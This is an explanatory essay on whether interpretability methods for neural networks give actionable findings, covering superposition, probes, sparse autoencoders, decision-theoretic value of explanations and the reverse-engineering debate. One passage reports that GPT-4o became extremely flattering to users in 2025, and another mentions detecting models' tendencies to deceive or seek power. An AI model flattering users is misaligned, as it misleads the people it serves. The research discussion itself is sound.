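# Can interpretability methods deliver actionable findings? Their limits of scale and accuracy

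## What interpretability methods do

Interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. The field exists because developers do not write a network's abilities by hand. They design a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network performs well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that developers do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms, and almost never do.

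Researchers have built many tools to close that gap. Critics complain that the tools require too many resources to apply to large models, or that the explanations are too inaccurate to trust. As a result, they say, the tools produce hypotheses but few actionable findings, meaning tested claims about a model that change someone's decision. Judging these complaints requires knowing what the tools operate on.

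### From text to activations

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, or piece of text. A token can be a whole word or a fragment of one, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains. To produce a paragraph, a program repeatedly runs the model, picks a token according to the probabilities and adds it to the text.

Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized model, is a convenient example because Google DeepMind's Gemma Team published its dimensions in *Gemma 2* (2024). Its vocabulary has 256,128 tokens, and the model stores a list of 3,584 numbers for each. It first looks up the list for every token in the input, then passes the lists through 42 layers in order.

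Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what a layer does as a pair of additions to each list:

new list = old list + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention moves information between tokens, so a name early in a sentence can affect the prediction at the end. Each layer of Gemma 2 9B has 16 attention heads, and each head computes a weighted mix of the lists at the current token and the tokens before it. The feed-forward block handles one token position at a time. It multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, applies a simple non-linear function to the results, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to 3,584 numbers. The values just after the non-linear function are the neurons.

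Each layer adds to the list, so the list is a running total. After layer 42, a final matrix turns the total at the last token into 256,128 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities.

An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer while processing an input. Unlike the network's weights, activations change with every prompt. Gemma 2 9B computes 3,584 of these numbers per token at each layer, so a 1,000-token prompt produces about 150 million of them before the first word of the reply.

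### Why the weights are not enough

Google released all 9.2 billion weights of this model, so anyone can inspect them, run the model on a prompt and see the output. The weights alone don't give anyone an understanding of the model's decision-making as Sharkey and colleagues define it. By their definition, a person understands a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

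Researchers also can't check every case. Even if they recorded only whether each of the 3,584 numbers in a single activation was positive or negative, the number of possible patterns would have 1,079 digits. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) call this the curse of dimensionality in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They see no way to understand or search such a space unless researchers can split it into independent parts and understand each one separately.

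Neurons in language models rarely stand for one thing, which makes them hard to interpret even though they are the obvious part to try. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text.

### Superposition

The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of shared neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) develops the idea using very small networks. The smallest useful example, from *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026), uses only two neurons and three colours.

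Two neurons can record red, green and blue if each colour has its own direction, whereas one neuron per colour would leave out green. The directions are spaced 120 degrees apart, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). A network stores a mixture by adding the three directions in proportion to the amount of each colour. To read a colour back, it multiplies the stored pair by that colour's direction, number by number, adds the two products, and replaces any negative result with zero.

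| Mixture (red, green, blue) | Stored on two neurons | Read back (red, green, blue) |
|---|---|---|
| Pure red (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Red and green (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Dark red (0.33, 0, 0) | (0.33, 0) | (0.33, 0, 0) |
| Salmon (1, 0.67, 0.67) | (0.33, 0) | (0.33, 0, 0) |

Pure red comes back unchanged. Red and green together come back as the right two colours at half strength, because each direction partly cancels the other, which researchers call interference. Dark red and salmon both produce the same pair of numbers, so no reading rule could tell them apart. The first neuron changes whenever any of the three colours changes, so someone who studied that neuron alone would find it responding to an odd mixture, much like the neuron for citations and Korean.

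The scheme works if the mixtures are sparse, meaning that few concepts are present at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that if no mixture contains more than two of the three colours, the stored pair identifies the mixture uniquely. This condition excludes salmon, which contains all three. Text plausibly meets a similar condition, since most passages are unrelated to most concepts. Elhage and colleagues observed the effect of sparsity by training a tiny network to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts often occurred together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

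A list of *n* numbers allows only *n* directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with *n*. So an activation of 3,584 numbers could hold many more than 3,584 concepts, provided that later layers can still read them. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the theory, the central condition is that a stored concept is useful only to the extent that its value can be read back despite the interference.

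If this picture is right, researchers have to find directions inside a model, each a particular pattern across many numbers. How far the picture holds is less settled. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks to real ones, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that some concepts have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

### The main families of method

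White-box methods read or change a model's weights or activations. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, including any written reasoning. Most interpretability methods are white-box, though the oldest family covered here includes both kinds.

Feature attribution scores each part of a prompt by how much it contributed to a particular output. A simple version deletes a word, runs the model again and records how far the probability of the original output falls. Other versions compute the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the list of numbers representing each token. This requires access to the model's weights. If a model that screens job applications rejects a candidate and the candidate's name gets the highest score, the resulting claim is that the name drove the rejection.

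A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a chosen property. To build one for sentiment, a researcher runs the model on sentences labelled positive or negative, saves the activation vectors from one layer, and fits a weight for each number in the vector so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. If the probe classifies new sentences correctly, the researcher can claim that the layer carries information about sentiment. This does not show that the model uses the information, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations rather than causes.

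Researchers use steering vectors to change a model's behaviour. They often find a direction by subtracting one activation from another. For example, the activation for "woman" minus the activation for "man" gives a rough gender direction. Adding the direction to the model's activations while it runs, at a chosen strength, changes the text it produces. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists refusal, sentiment, truth and political beliefs among the things researchers have treated as directions. When adding a "refusal" direction makes a model turn down requests it would otherwise answer, researchers claim that the direction has a causal effect on refusal, which a probe cannot establish.

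A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that researchers claim a model uses to perform a particular task. They usually find it by activation patching. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as one about the Colosseum and one about the Louvre. Then they run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace one component's output with its output from the Louvre run. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, one such replacement changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France". The circuit includes only the components whose replacement changes the answer.

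Probes, steering vectors and patching experiments all start from a concept or task that the researcher has already thought of, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a second, smaller network trained on a large set of unlabelled activations. It learns a dictionary of directions, called latents, and reconstructs each activation as a sum of only a few of them. The dictionary can have many more latents than the activation has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons. A person or another model then labels each latent by examining the text on which it is most active. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept, which would undo superposition. However, training rewards only close reconstruction from few latents, so separate evidence is needed to show that the latents match the model's own concepts.

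Activation verbalizers, which don't use a dictionary, are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the change as replacing the sparse autoencoder's code with an English description. Some researchers train verbalizers on questions about a prompt whose answers they already know. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead train another model to rebuild the original activation from the description alone, and reward the verbalizer for descriptions that make a close rebuild possible. The claim is that the descriptions report what the activation encodes, including things that never appear in the model's output.

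### Unscalable and inaccurate

A method is unscalable when the computation or human time it needs grows too fast with the size of the model. A method that needs a lot of either can still be scalable. A linear probe does one multiplication for each number in an activation, so it needs twice as many for the largest Gemma 2 model (4,608) as for the smallest (2,304), even though the largest has ten times as many weights.

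A circuit search that patches every connection separately needs one run of the model per connection. The smallest Gemma 2 model has 234 components, counting attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and about 26,500 possible connections between them. The largest has 1,518 components and about 1.1 million connections. Each run of the largest model also takes roughly ten times more compute, so the total compute rises more than four-hundredfold. Ferrando and colleagues call this kind of search impractical for large models. They add that it takes human labour, because somebody has to design the paired prompts and then use knowledge of the subject to pick out the important parts of the network.

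The compute a verbalizer needs depends mostly on how much text it is applied to. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the company's verbalizer generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, which makes it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript.

A method is inaccurate when its explanation does not match the computation the model performs. This match is usually called faithfulness. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes Camburu's definition of faithfulness as the accuracy with which an explanation describes the model's decision-making process. Camburu distinguishes this from whether the explanation gives good grounds for the answer. If a model reaches its answer for a bad reason, a faithful explanation describes that reason.

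Faithfulness is also distinct from plausibility, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines as how convincing an explanation is to people. For example, Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. An explanation of such a model that pointed to fins and scales would convince almost anyone despite being unfaithful, while a more faithful one that pointed to fingers would look like an error in the method.

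Reducing computation can also reduce accuracy. Ferrando and colleagues describe edge attribution patching, a shortcut for circuit searches that uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once. It needs two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass to compute the gradients, whereas the full search on the largest Gemma 2 model would need over a million runs. But the estimate assumes that effects are linear, and where they are not, it can give a low score to a component that matters.

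## When a claim about a model's internals is actionable

A claim can pass a test that could have refuted it and still not be actionable, because many well-tested facts about networks don't change what anyone does. Many claims have not passed such a test. Sharkey and colleagues write that a description of what a component does is only a hypothesis until researchers validate it, and that interpretability researchers have commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions.

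### A neuron for doctors or for men

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with an invented example. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The English sentence doesn't indicate the doctor's gender, but the Spanish one has to, and the model picks the masculine. It may be following the Spanish convention of defaulting to the masculine, or it may have learned to assume that doctors are men.

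Now suppose a researcher finds a single neuron that causes the masculine "el". In the example's training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the neuron would fire on the same sentences whether it tracks doctors or men. More data of the same kind won't show which one it tracks. Activation patching won't either, since it would only confirm that the neuron controls the article, which is true in both cases.

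The researcher needs out-of-distribution data, meaning sentences of a kind that the training set lacks. Two would be a start:

| Sentence | If the neuron tracks doctors | If the neuron tracks men |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor lost her stethoscope | Fires | Stays silent |
| The carpenter lost his hammer | Stays silent | Fires |

The right decision depends on the result. If the neuron tracks doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession, and its developer has a reason to rebalance the training data. If it tracks men, it helps the model mark gender as Spanish grammar requires, and switching it off would spoil correct translations. Lee and colleagues say that in this second case the neuron's role does not imply bias. That seems right about the neuron, but the model may still be biased. If a neuron for men fires on a sentence that mentions no man, an earlier part of the network has already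 inferred the doctor's gender, and the researcher still has to find out how.

The same ambiguity occurs in real models. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment in which people interpreted directions inside BERT, an older language model, by reading the text that most activated each direction. The interpretations of the same direction differed dramatically depending on the dataset the text came from.

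### What a claim has to survive

Lee and colleagues want claims about internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some possible result would prove it wrong. It is reproducible if it holds up when researchers repeat the analysis or vary the inputs slightly. It is predictive if it specifies what the model will do in untested conditions. In the translation example, both readings are falsifiable and reproducible, which is why Lee and colleagues call those properties necessary but not sufficient for action. The developer can decide whether to intervene only by using the readings' differing predictions about unfamiliar sentences.

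Calls for falsifiability predate most current methods. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos criticised the field for relying too much on visualisations and too little on falsifiable hypotheses. They considered intuition an essential first step, but as likely to mislead as to enlighten.

Lee and colleagues grade four families of method against their three standards, and none passes all three. Linear probes do best, passing on reproducibility and getting a "maybe" on the other two. Sparse autoencoders get two maybes and fail on reproducibility. Concept bottleneck models, which force a network to predict through expert-labelled concepts, pass on falsifiability but fail on prediction. Explanations based on a model's attention fail all three. These grades are a position paper's judgements rather than measurements, so a "maybe" mostly means that the answer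 depends on how carefully a researcher uses the method.

Sharkey and colleagues list several tests for a claim about a model's internals, some much harder to pass than others. The first is whether a description of a component predicts how strongly it will activate on new inputs. A harder test is to build a replacement, as researchers did when they believed they understood how an image network detects curves and swapped the relevant parts for simple handmade ones. The hardest is to use the claim to outperform rival methods on realistic engineering tasks that the researchers did not cherry-pick. Sharkey and colleagues found such comparisons relatively uncommon as of early 2025, and the results inconsistent.

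### Concreteness and validation

That last test checks whether the claim is useful, and in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want the whole field to do the same. They call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions toward goals outside interpretability. An action is a decision that a person would not have made without the insight, and publishing another interpretability paper doesn't count as one.

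They treat actionability as a matter of degree, along two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from "could inform safety research" at one end to full implementation details at the other. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. They give examples of three combinations:

- **Low concreteness, low validation.** In 2021 Geva and colleagues proposed that a feed-forward block works like a lookup table, matching patterns in its input and adding stored content in response. They did not recommend a specific action.
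- **High concreteness, low validation.** Several groups have proposed ways to check the internals of scientific models so that scientists know when to trust the predictions. The proposals are specific, but nobody has shown that they work.
- **High concreteness, high validation.** Model editing changes a fact that a model has learned by altering selected weights, without full retraining. Its developers specified the procedure exactly and measured the effect.

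The fourth combination hardly arises, because nobody can validate an action that nobody has specified.

The first and last examples are connected, because editing methods drew on the lookup-table idea. The earliest such method that Orgad and colleagues cite appeared only a year after that idea. So a low score when a piece of work is assessed is a poor guide to what others will do with it later. Orgad and colleagues accept this and do not ask all research to be immediately actionable, which leaves room for the curiosity-driven work that some researchers defend.

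They would judge an action's success by comparing it with what people outside the field would do anyway. A method that changes a model's behaviour should beat prompting and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Its effect should carry over to other models and random seeds without changing unrelated behaviour. For the translation model, suppressing the neuron would have to reduce biased guesses more than an instruction in the prompt does, without making translations of sentences about men worse. If an explanation is meant for a user, such as a doctor reading a diagnosis, the user should understand it and make better decisions with it. For regulators, a method should make audits or similar controls more feasible, and cheaper than blunt measures such as pausing deployment.

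Orgad and colleagues report that at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who flagged them as insufficiently actionable. This figure is hard to interpret. Counting a paper on one reviewer's objection inflates it, but people submitting to a workshop on actionability had presumably tried harder than most to be useful, which would lower it. Orgad and colleagues also cite a 2024 analysis by Mosbach and colleagues, which is better evidence because it looks at what other researchers did with the work. They cite interpretability papers mostly for their ideas, and rarely credit them with changing how anyone trains, designs or evaluates a model. In a companion post, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), Orgad's team rates most existing work low on both concreteness and validation.

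### What a signal is worth

In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman agrees with the goal but considers the guidance too loose. If researchers choose a concrete task, give people explanations and see a small improvement, they can't tell whether the method was weak, the task left little room to improve, or the participants were aiming for a different score from the one the researchers used. The same objection applies to Google DeepMind's proposal to judge methods on practical problems, including proxy tasks, unless researchers fully specify each task.

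Hullman wants researchers to write down the possible states of the world, the actions available, the signal that the decision-maker sees, and a score for every combination of action and state. They also need to know how often each signal occurs with each state. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, then define the value of a signal:

value of signal = expected utility of the best choice with the signal − expected utility of the best choice without it

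In symbols, with *a* for the action, *s* for the state, *v* for the signal and *u* for the score, this is

Δ = E_v[ max_a E(u(a, s) | v) ] − max_a E(u(a, s))

The maximum is inside the outer average in the first term because the decision-maker can choose a different action for each signal. If the signal never changes the best action, the two terms are equal and the signal's value is zero.

In a hypothetical case, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a hidden defect. Shipping a defective model would mean a loss of 100, while retraining would mean a loss of 15 and remove any defect. Without a test, the average loss from shipping is 20 (20% of 100), so the developer retrains and loses 15.

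Suppose the developer now has a test that catches 80% of defects and gives a false alarm on 10% of sound models. It raises an alarm 24% of the time: 16% from real defects and 8% from false alarms. The chance of a defect is two in three after an alarm, so the developer retrains, and about 5% without one, so the developer ships. The expected loss is 24% of the retraining loss of 15, plus 100 times the 4% chance of shipping a missed defect, or 3.6 + 4 = 7.6. The test is therefore worth 15 − 7.6 = 7.4.

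| Test | Defects caught | False alarms | Expected loss | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 15 | 0 |
| Weak test | 30% | 10% | 15 | 0 |
| Cheaper test | 70% | 10% | 9.3 | 5.7 |
| Better test | 80% | 10% | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Perfect test | 100% | 0% | 3 | 12 |

If the better test reads activations and the cheaper one reads only the model's answers, choosing the white-box test gains 1.7, not 7.4, so it's not worthwhile if that test costs over 1.7 more to run. The developer could also run both and retrain whenever either raises an alarm. If the tests make their errors independently, the expected loss then falls to 6.3, and adding the white-box test to the cheaper one gains 3.0. If instead the white-box test catches every defect the cheaper one catches, and both give the same false alarms, adding it gains only 1.7. So a fair comparison needs to record which defects each method misses as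 well as how many.

The weak test provides some information, but it is worthless because the developer retrains whatever it shows. An alarm raises the chance of a defect from 20% to 43%, but the absence of an alarm only lowers it to 16%. Shipping would then have an expected loss of 16, which is still more than the loss from retraining. Higher stakes can make a good test worthless too. If shipping a defect causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the expected loss from shipping is about 53 even when the 80% test raises no alarm, so the developer again retrains every time. For severe risks, then, a test has to be very accurate before the absence of an alarm can justify a release.

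### Information that nobody uses

The formula assumes a decision-maker who makes perfect use of the signal. Guo and colleagues also measured how a less capable one performs in a small audit. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic comments. The auditor was a third language model, Qwen3-14B, used in place of a human. It saw a prompt, one model's continuation, and descriptions of the one to five most important sparse autoencoder latents, and had to decide whether to flag the model.

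They calculated that the top three latents contained nearly all the information that the decision required, but the simulated auditor, Qwen3-14B, barely used it. Its accuracy did not improve with one or two latents, and rose by only 2 percentage points with three and 4 with five. The calculation suggests that the gain was small because the auditor failed to use the latents, not because they were uninformative. An ordinary study would have reported the gain without distinguishing between these explanations. People might use the information better or worse than Qwen3-14B did, so the size of its shortfall is weak evidence about human auditors.

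Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal reasoner gains nothing from explanations. For example, a doctor might have a chest X-ray and a model's risk score, and then receive a heatmap of the regions that influenced the score. A program computed the heatmap from the X-ray and the score, so it adds no new information about the patient. It can only help a real doctor notice something that was already there. Hullman concludes that the task sets the limit on performance, whichever explanation method people use.

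The proof assumes that the explanation is a fixed function of the model's input and output. That is reasonable when the unknown is a fact about a patient and the model stays the same, but not when the unknown is a fact about the model, because two models can give the same answer to the same prompt with different activations. An auditor who sees the activations may therefore learn something that the prompt and answer don't reveal. So the result doesn't rule out that white-box methods could help even an ideal reasoner find hidden defects.

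### What each definition leaves out

Lee and colleagues' three standards are for judging whether a claim is sound, not whether anyone needs it. A claim about the translation neuron could meet all three and still be of no interest to a company that doesn't translate into gendered languages.

Orgad and colleagues' definition includes the decision but does not measure how much it improved. The definition also works badly for reassuring results. If a shipped defect cost only 50 in the example above, the developer would ship by default, and a test that raised no alarm would leave that plan unchanged. Under this definition, the test would look useless on that occasion. The value-of-information formula still assigns the test value, because it averages over every result the test could have produced, including the alarms that would have stopped the release.

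A decision-theoretic measure can give a wrong explanation a high score. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that influenced a classifier's output improved people's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words improved it by 7 points, and the margins of error overlap. The random highlights would count as reasonably successful if better decisions were the only criterion, though they contained no information about the classifier. Explanations therefore also need to be tested for faithfulness to the model.

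The formula also needs numbers that developers often don't have. Nobody knows exactly how much harm a hidden defect would do. Guo and colleagues address this by computing the value under a range of scoring rules and reporting the worst case, though Hullman concedes that someone still has to choose which decision problem to study. A more serious difficulty is that the list of states may leave out a defect nobody has thought of. Guo and colleagues' method requires a state with a definite true answer, and labelled cases to estimate how often each signal occurs with it. Developers can add "some defect we haven't thought of" to the list, but they have no labelled examples of it, so they can't estimate how many such defects a test would catch.

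## The dispute over complete understanding

A developer who understood the whole network might catch even a defect no one had listed, because researchers would find the faulty mechanism while mapping everything else. Some researchers are pursuing complete understanding, and they usually call this work reverse engineering. Others think it is impossible or not worth the effort.

### The case for taking the whole network apart

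Chris Olah, now head of interpretability research at Anthropic, set out the programme with colleagues in *Zoom In* (2020), a study of the image-recognition network InceptionV1. They proposed that networks consist of features, which detect things a person can name, and circuits, in which weights combine simple features into more complex ones. One car detector, for example, responded to windows in the upper part of its view and wheels in the lower part. If the whole network worked like this, someone could in principle read it from end to end, as a programmer reads unfamiliar code.

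Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the practical case for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wants something like an MRI scan for models that could reveal a tendency to deceive or seek power, and he set his company the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He worries that developers may build enormously powerful systems before anyone can inspect them.

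Later that year Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from complete reverse engineering towards narrower practical goals, and two researchers defended the older ambition. Leo Gao of OpenAI argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that understanding generalises. A fix that passes today's tests may fail on the next model, but someone who knows why the problem arose is more likely to be able to tell when the fix will stop working. David Bau of Northeastern University defended basic science in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), arguing that researchers who work only on problems whose benefits they can already measure will miss questions whose importance nobody sees yet.

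History offers some support. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) reminds discouraged colleagues that number theory seemed irrelevant until modern encryption, and information theory until digital communication. But such lists prove little because they leave out the fields that stayed irrelevant.

### The argument from complexity

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that complete understanding requires an implausible amount of compression. A large model's weights can fill a terabyte, while an explanation that a person could hold in mind might fill a few pages. They doubt that an explanation that short could capture most of what the model does. Scientists who study other complex systems rarely work upwards from the smallest parts. Meteorologists,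 for example, forecast storms from pressure and temperature without tracking molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should similarly study high-level patterns in a model's activations.

Potts replies to a general form of this argument, in which faithful explanations grow with the system until people can't use them. He says neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up. He is right about access, since a researcher can record every activation in a network and rerun it exactly, which no biologist can do with a cell. But Hendrycks and Hiscott object to the length of the explanation, which good access doesn't shorten. Biologists have also succeeded mostly through partial explanations at several levels, which is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

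Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is more pessimistic still. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad* reports that in October 2024 he said he didn't believe, for fundamental reasons, that anyone would ever interpret what happens inside neural networks. He put his hope in systems that reach an answer through interpretable steps.

### Building interpretable models instead

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had already argued for replacing opaque models. If an explanation always agreed with the model, she reasoned, people could use the explanation and discard the model. If it sometimes disagrees, it is wrong about some cases, and the user may not know which. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used to estimate whether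 a defendant will reoffend. A few rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS did.

However, nobody knows how to write a chatbot as a few rules. Rudin has since acknowledged this in a position paper she co-wrote for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. In that paper, *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) still prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but say that large language models have no known interpretable-by-design form, so explaining them after the fact is often the only option. Rudin's argument therefore remains strong for a bank scoring loan applications but is of little use to the developer of a language model.

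Gao's team at OpenAI has tried a compromise, training small language models in which most weights are zero. With fewer connections, the circuits are smaller and easier to trace. These models need far more computation than ordinary ones to reach the same ability, so for now researchers study them but don't use them as replacements.

### Whether engineers get anything out of it

In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), a series of posts, MIT researcher Stephen Casper concluded that the field had produced few tools an engineer would choose to solve a real problem. He thought researchers too often demonstrated their methods on toy problems and judged the results by intuition.

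Potts thinks the related complaint that interpretability hasn't improved AI is unfair. One of his examples is the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. This discovery helped researchers design better alternatives to the standard architecture. He also argues that every major innovation came from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, including informal analysis of attention.

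This argument succeeds partly because it defines interpretability broadly. If any careful look inside a network counts, then interpretability has contributed to almost every improvement. Casper was asking about tools that an engineer could use, and a discovery about attention heads is not such a tool, though it was valuable to the people who designed the next architecture.

Another objection draws on Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", the claim that simple methods with more computation eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge. On this view, improvements inspired by interpretability will not last. Potts offers a counterexample in how models keep track of word order. Early language models gave each position in the text its own fixed code. Researchers studied where this failed and replaced it with schemes that helped models handle very long inputs. Enlarging the old scheme would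 not have achieved this. The example shows that understanding can make a method more scalable, though here too Potts uses "interpretability" broadly.

Potts concedes much more on safety. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering to its users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody analysed the model's circuits or activations to find or fix it. Potts wrote that August that he still had no success story to point to. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risk, he would rely on adversarial testing of behaviour in the near term, and invest in interpretability for when such tests start to fail.

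### Methods without foundations

Moshkovitz and colleagues attribute the field's limited influence to researchers inventing methods before deciding what an explanation is for. To measure this, they used a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. By the model's count, 77% proposed a new method, 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and 11% included a study with users.

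The low figures are unreliable. The team checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and disagreed with 12% of them, so misreadings alone could produce a share of about 11%. Errors at that rate are far too few to explain the 77% figure.

They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. More had picked a method because it was easy to implement (52.9%) than because rigorous research supported it (29.4%), and 44.1% did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Yet about three-quarters said explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. The explanations may have helped, but people who can't check an explanation's quality may struggle to know why it helped. Even random highlights, after all, seemed to help people spot fake hotel reviews.

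One defence is that deep learning also advanced faster than its theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep-learning researchers could see their prediction scores improve, whereas explanation researchers have no comparably clear signal of progress.

They exempt work on model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding. The exemption covers Bau's curiosity-driven research, and Olah's programme as long as it is only a science. It does not obviously cover Amodei's MRI scan, which he promises will be useful to people who have to decide whether a model is safe.

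### The cat-and-car neuron

In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, dated 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata no longer stands by some of the best-known evidence in *Zoom In*, which he co-wrote. He argues that he and others were wrong to think that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and concludes that complete understanding looks more achievable than he had feared. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. He works for Goodfire, an interpretability company valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, so he has an interest in the field's prospects.

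Researchers can study a network directly if most of its neurons have coherent functions. But if superposition mixes unrelated features within neurons, researchers must first separate those features with a method such as a sparse autoencoder, then trust that the result represents the original network accurately.

The most famous evidence for scrambling was an InceptionV1 neuron that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata looked at the images again and saw that both contain a V shape. IBTimes UK reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes have the opposite effect. A unifying label is easy to invent after the fact, so the strongest evidence for the V-shape reading is the neuron's response to flames and rounded shapes, which a cat-or-car reading does not predict. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black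 Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V as their common feature.

*Zoom In* also showed a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, as if stored there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit in which a feature is stored and recovered this way.

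Cammarata's third piece of evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. The original researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He made ordinary architectural improvements, kept the network's size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of those neurons became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated things in one neuron. This counts against superposition, which predicts more packing as a network runs out of room. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did pack unrelated concepts together, but how often real networks do the same is still an open question.

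Cammarata's alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new triggers from its existing ones during training. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its triggers were arbitrary. If Cammarata is right, a researcher who knows a neuron's main function can make a reasonable guess at its other functions, whereas under superposition the main function would give no clue to the others.

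### The 90% figure

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These estimates come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

A pole is one end of a neuron's range. Neurons in many recent language models can take large negative values as well as large positive ones, and the audit counts the two ends separately. A neuron that responded to sailing at one end and tax law at the other would count as two poles with one job each. So even if Cammarata's figures are right, they don't mean that 90% of neurons have a single job. If the two ends were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each end, and those two jobs could differ.

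The comparison with earlier results also needs care. The Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a second audit, this one of GPT-2 XL, the older model that Cammarata's project at OpenAI studied in 2023.

| Model | Year of audit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | 1.7% of neurons interpretable |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | About 70% of 500 sampled neurons have one main meaning |
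| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | About 90% of poles have one main job |

Most of the rise happened on the same model, so it must come from better tools, a different standard for success, or both. Sampling error for 500 neurons is only about four percentage points either way, far too small to explain the rise. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, admires the essay but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

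Cammarata says the number depends on how weak an activation has to be before the audit ignores it, and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for Donald Trump, for instance, also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. When he counts only strong activations, in small samples he examined more closely, he puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures nearer to 97%. He included a single score partly because early readers felt lost without one.

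### A more formal test

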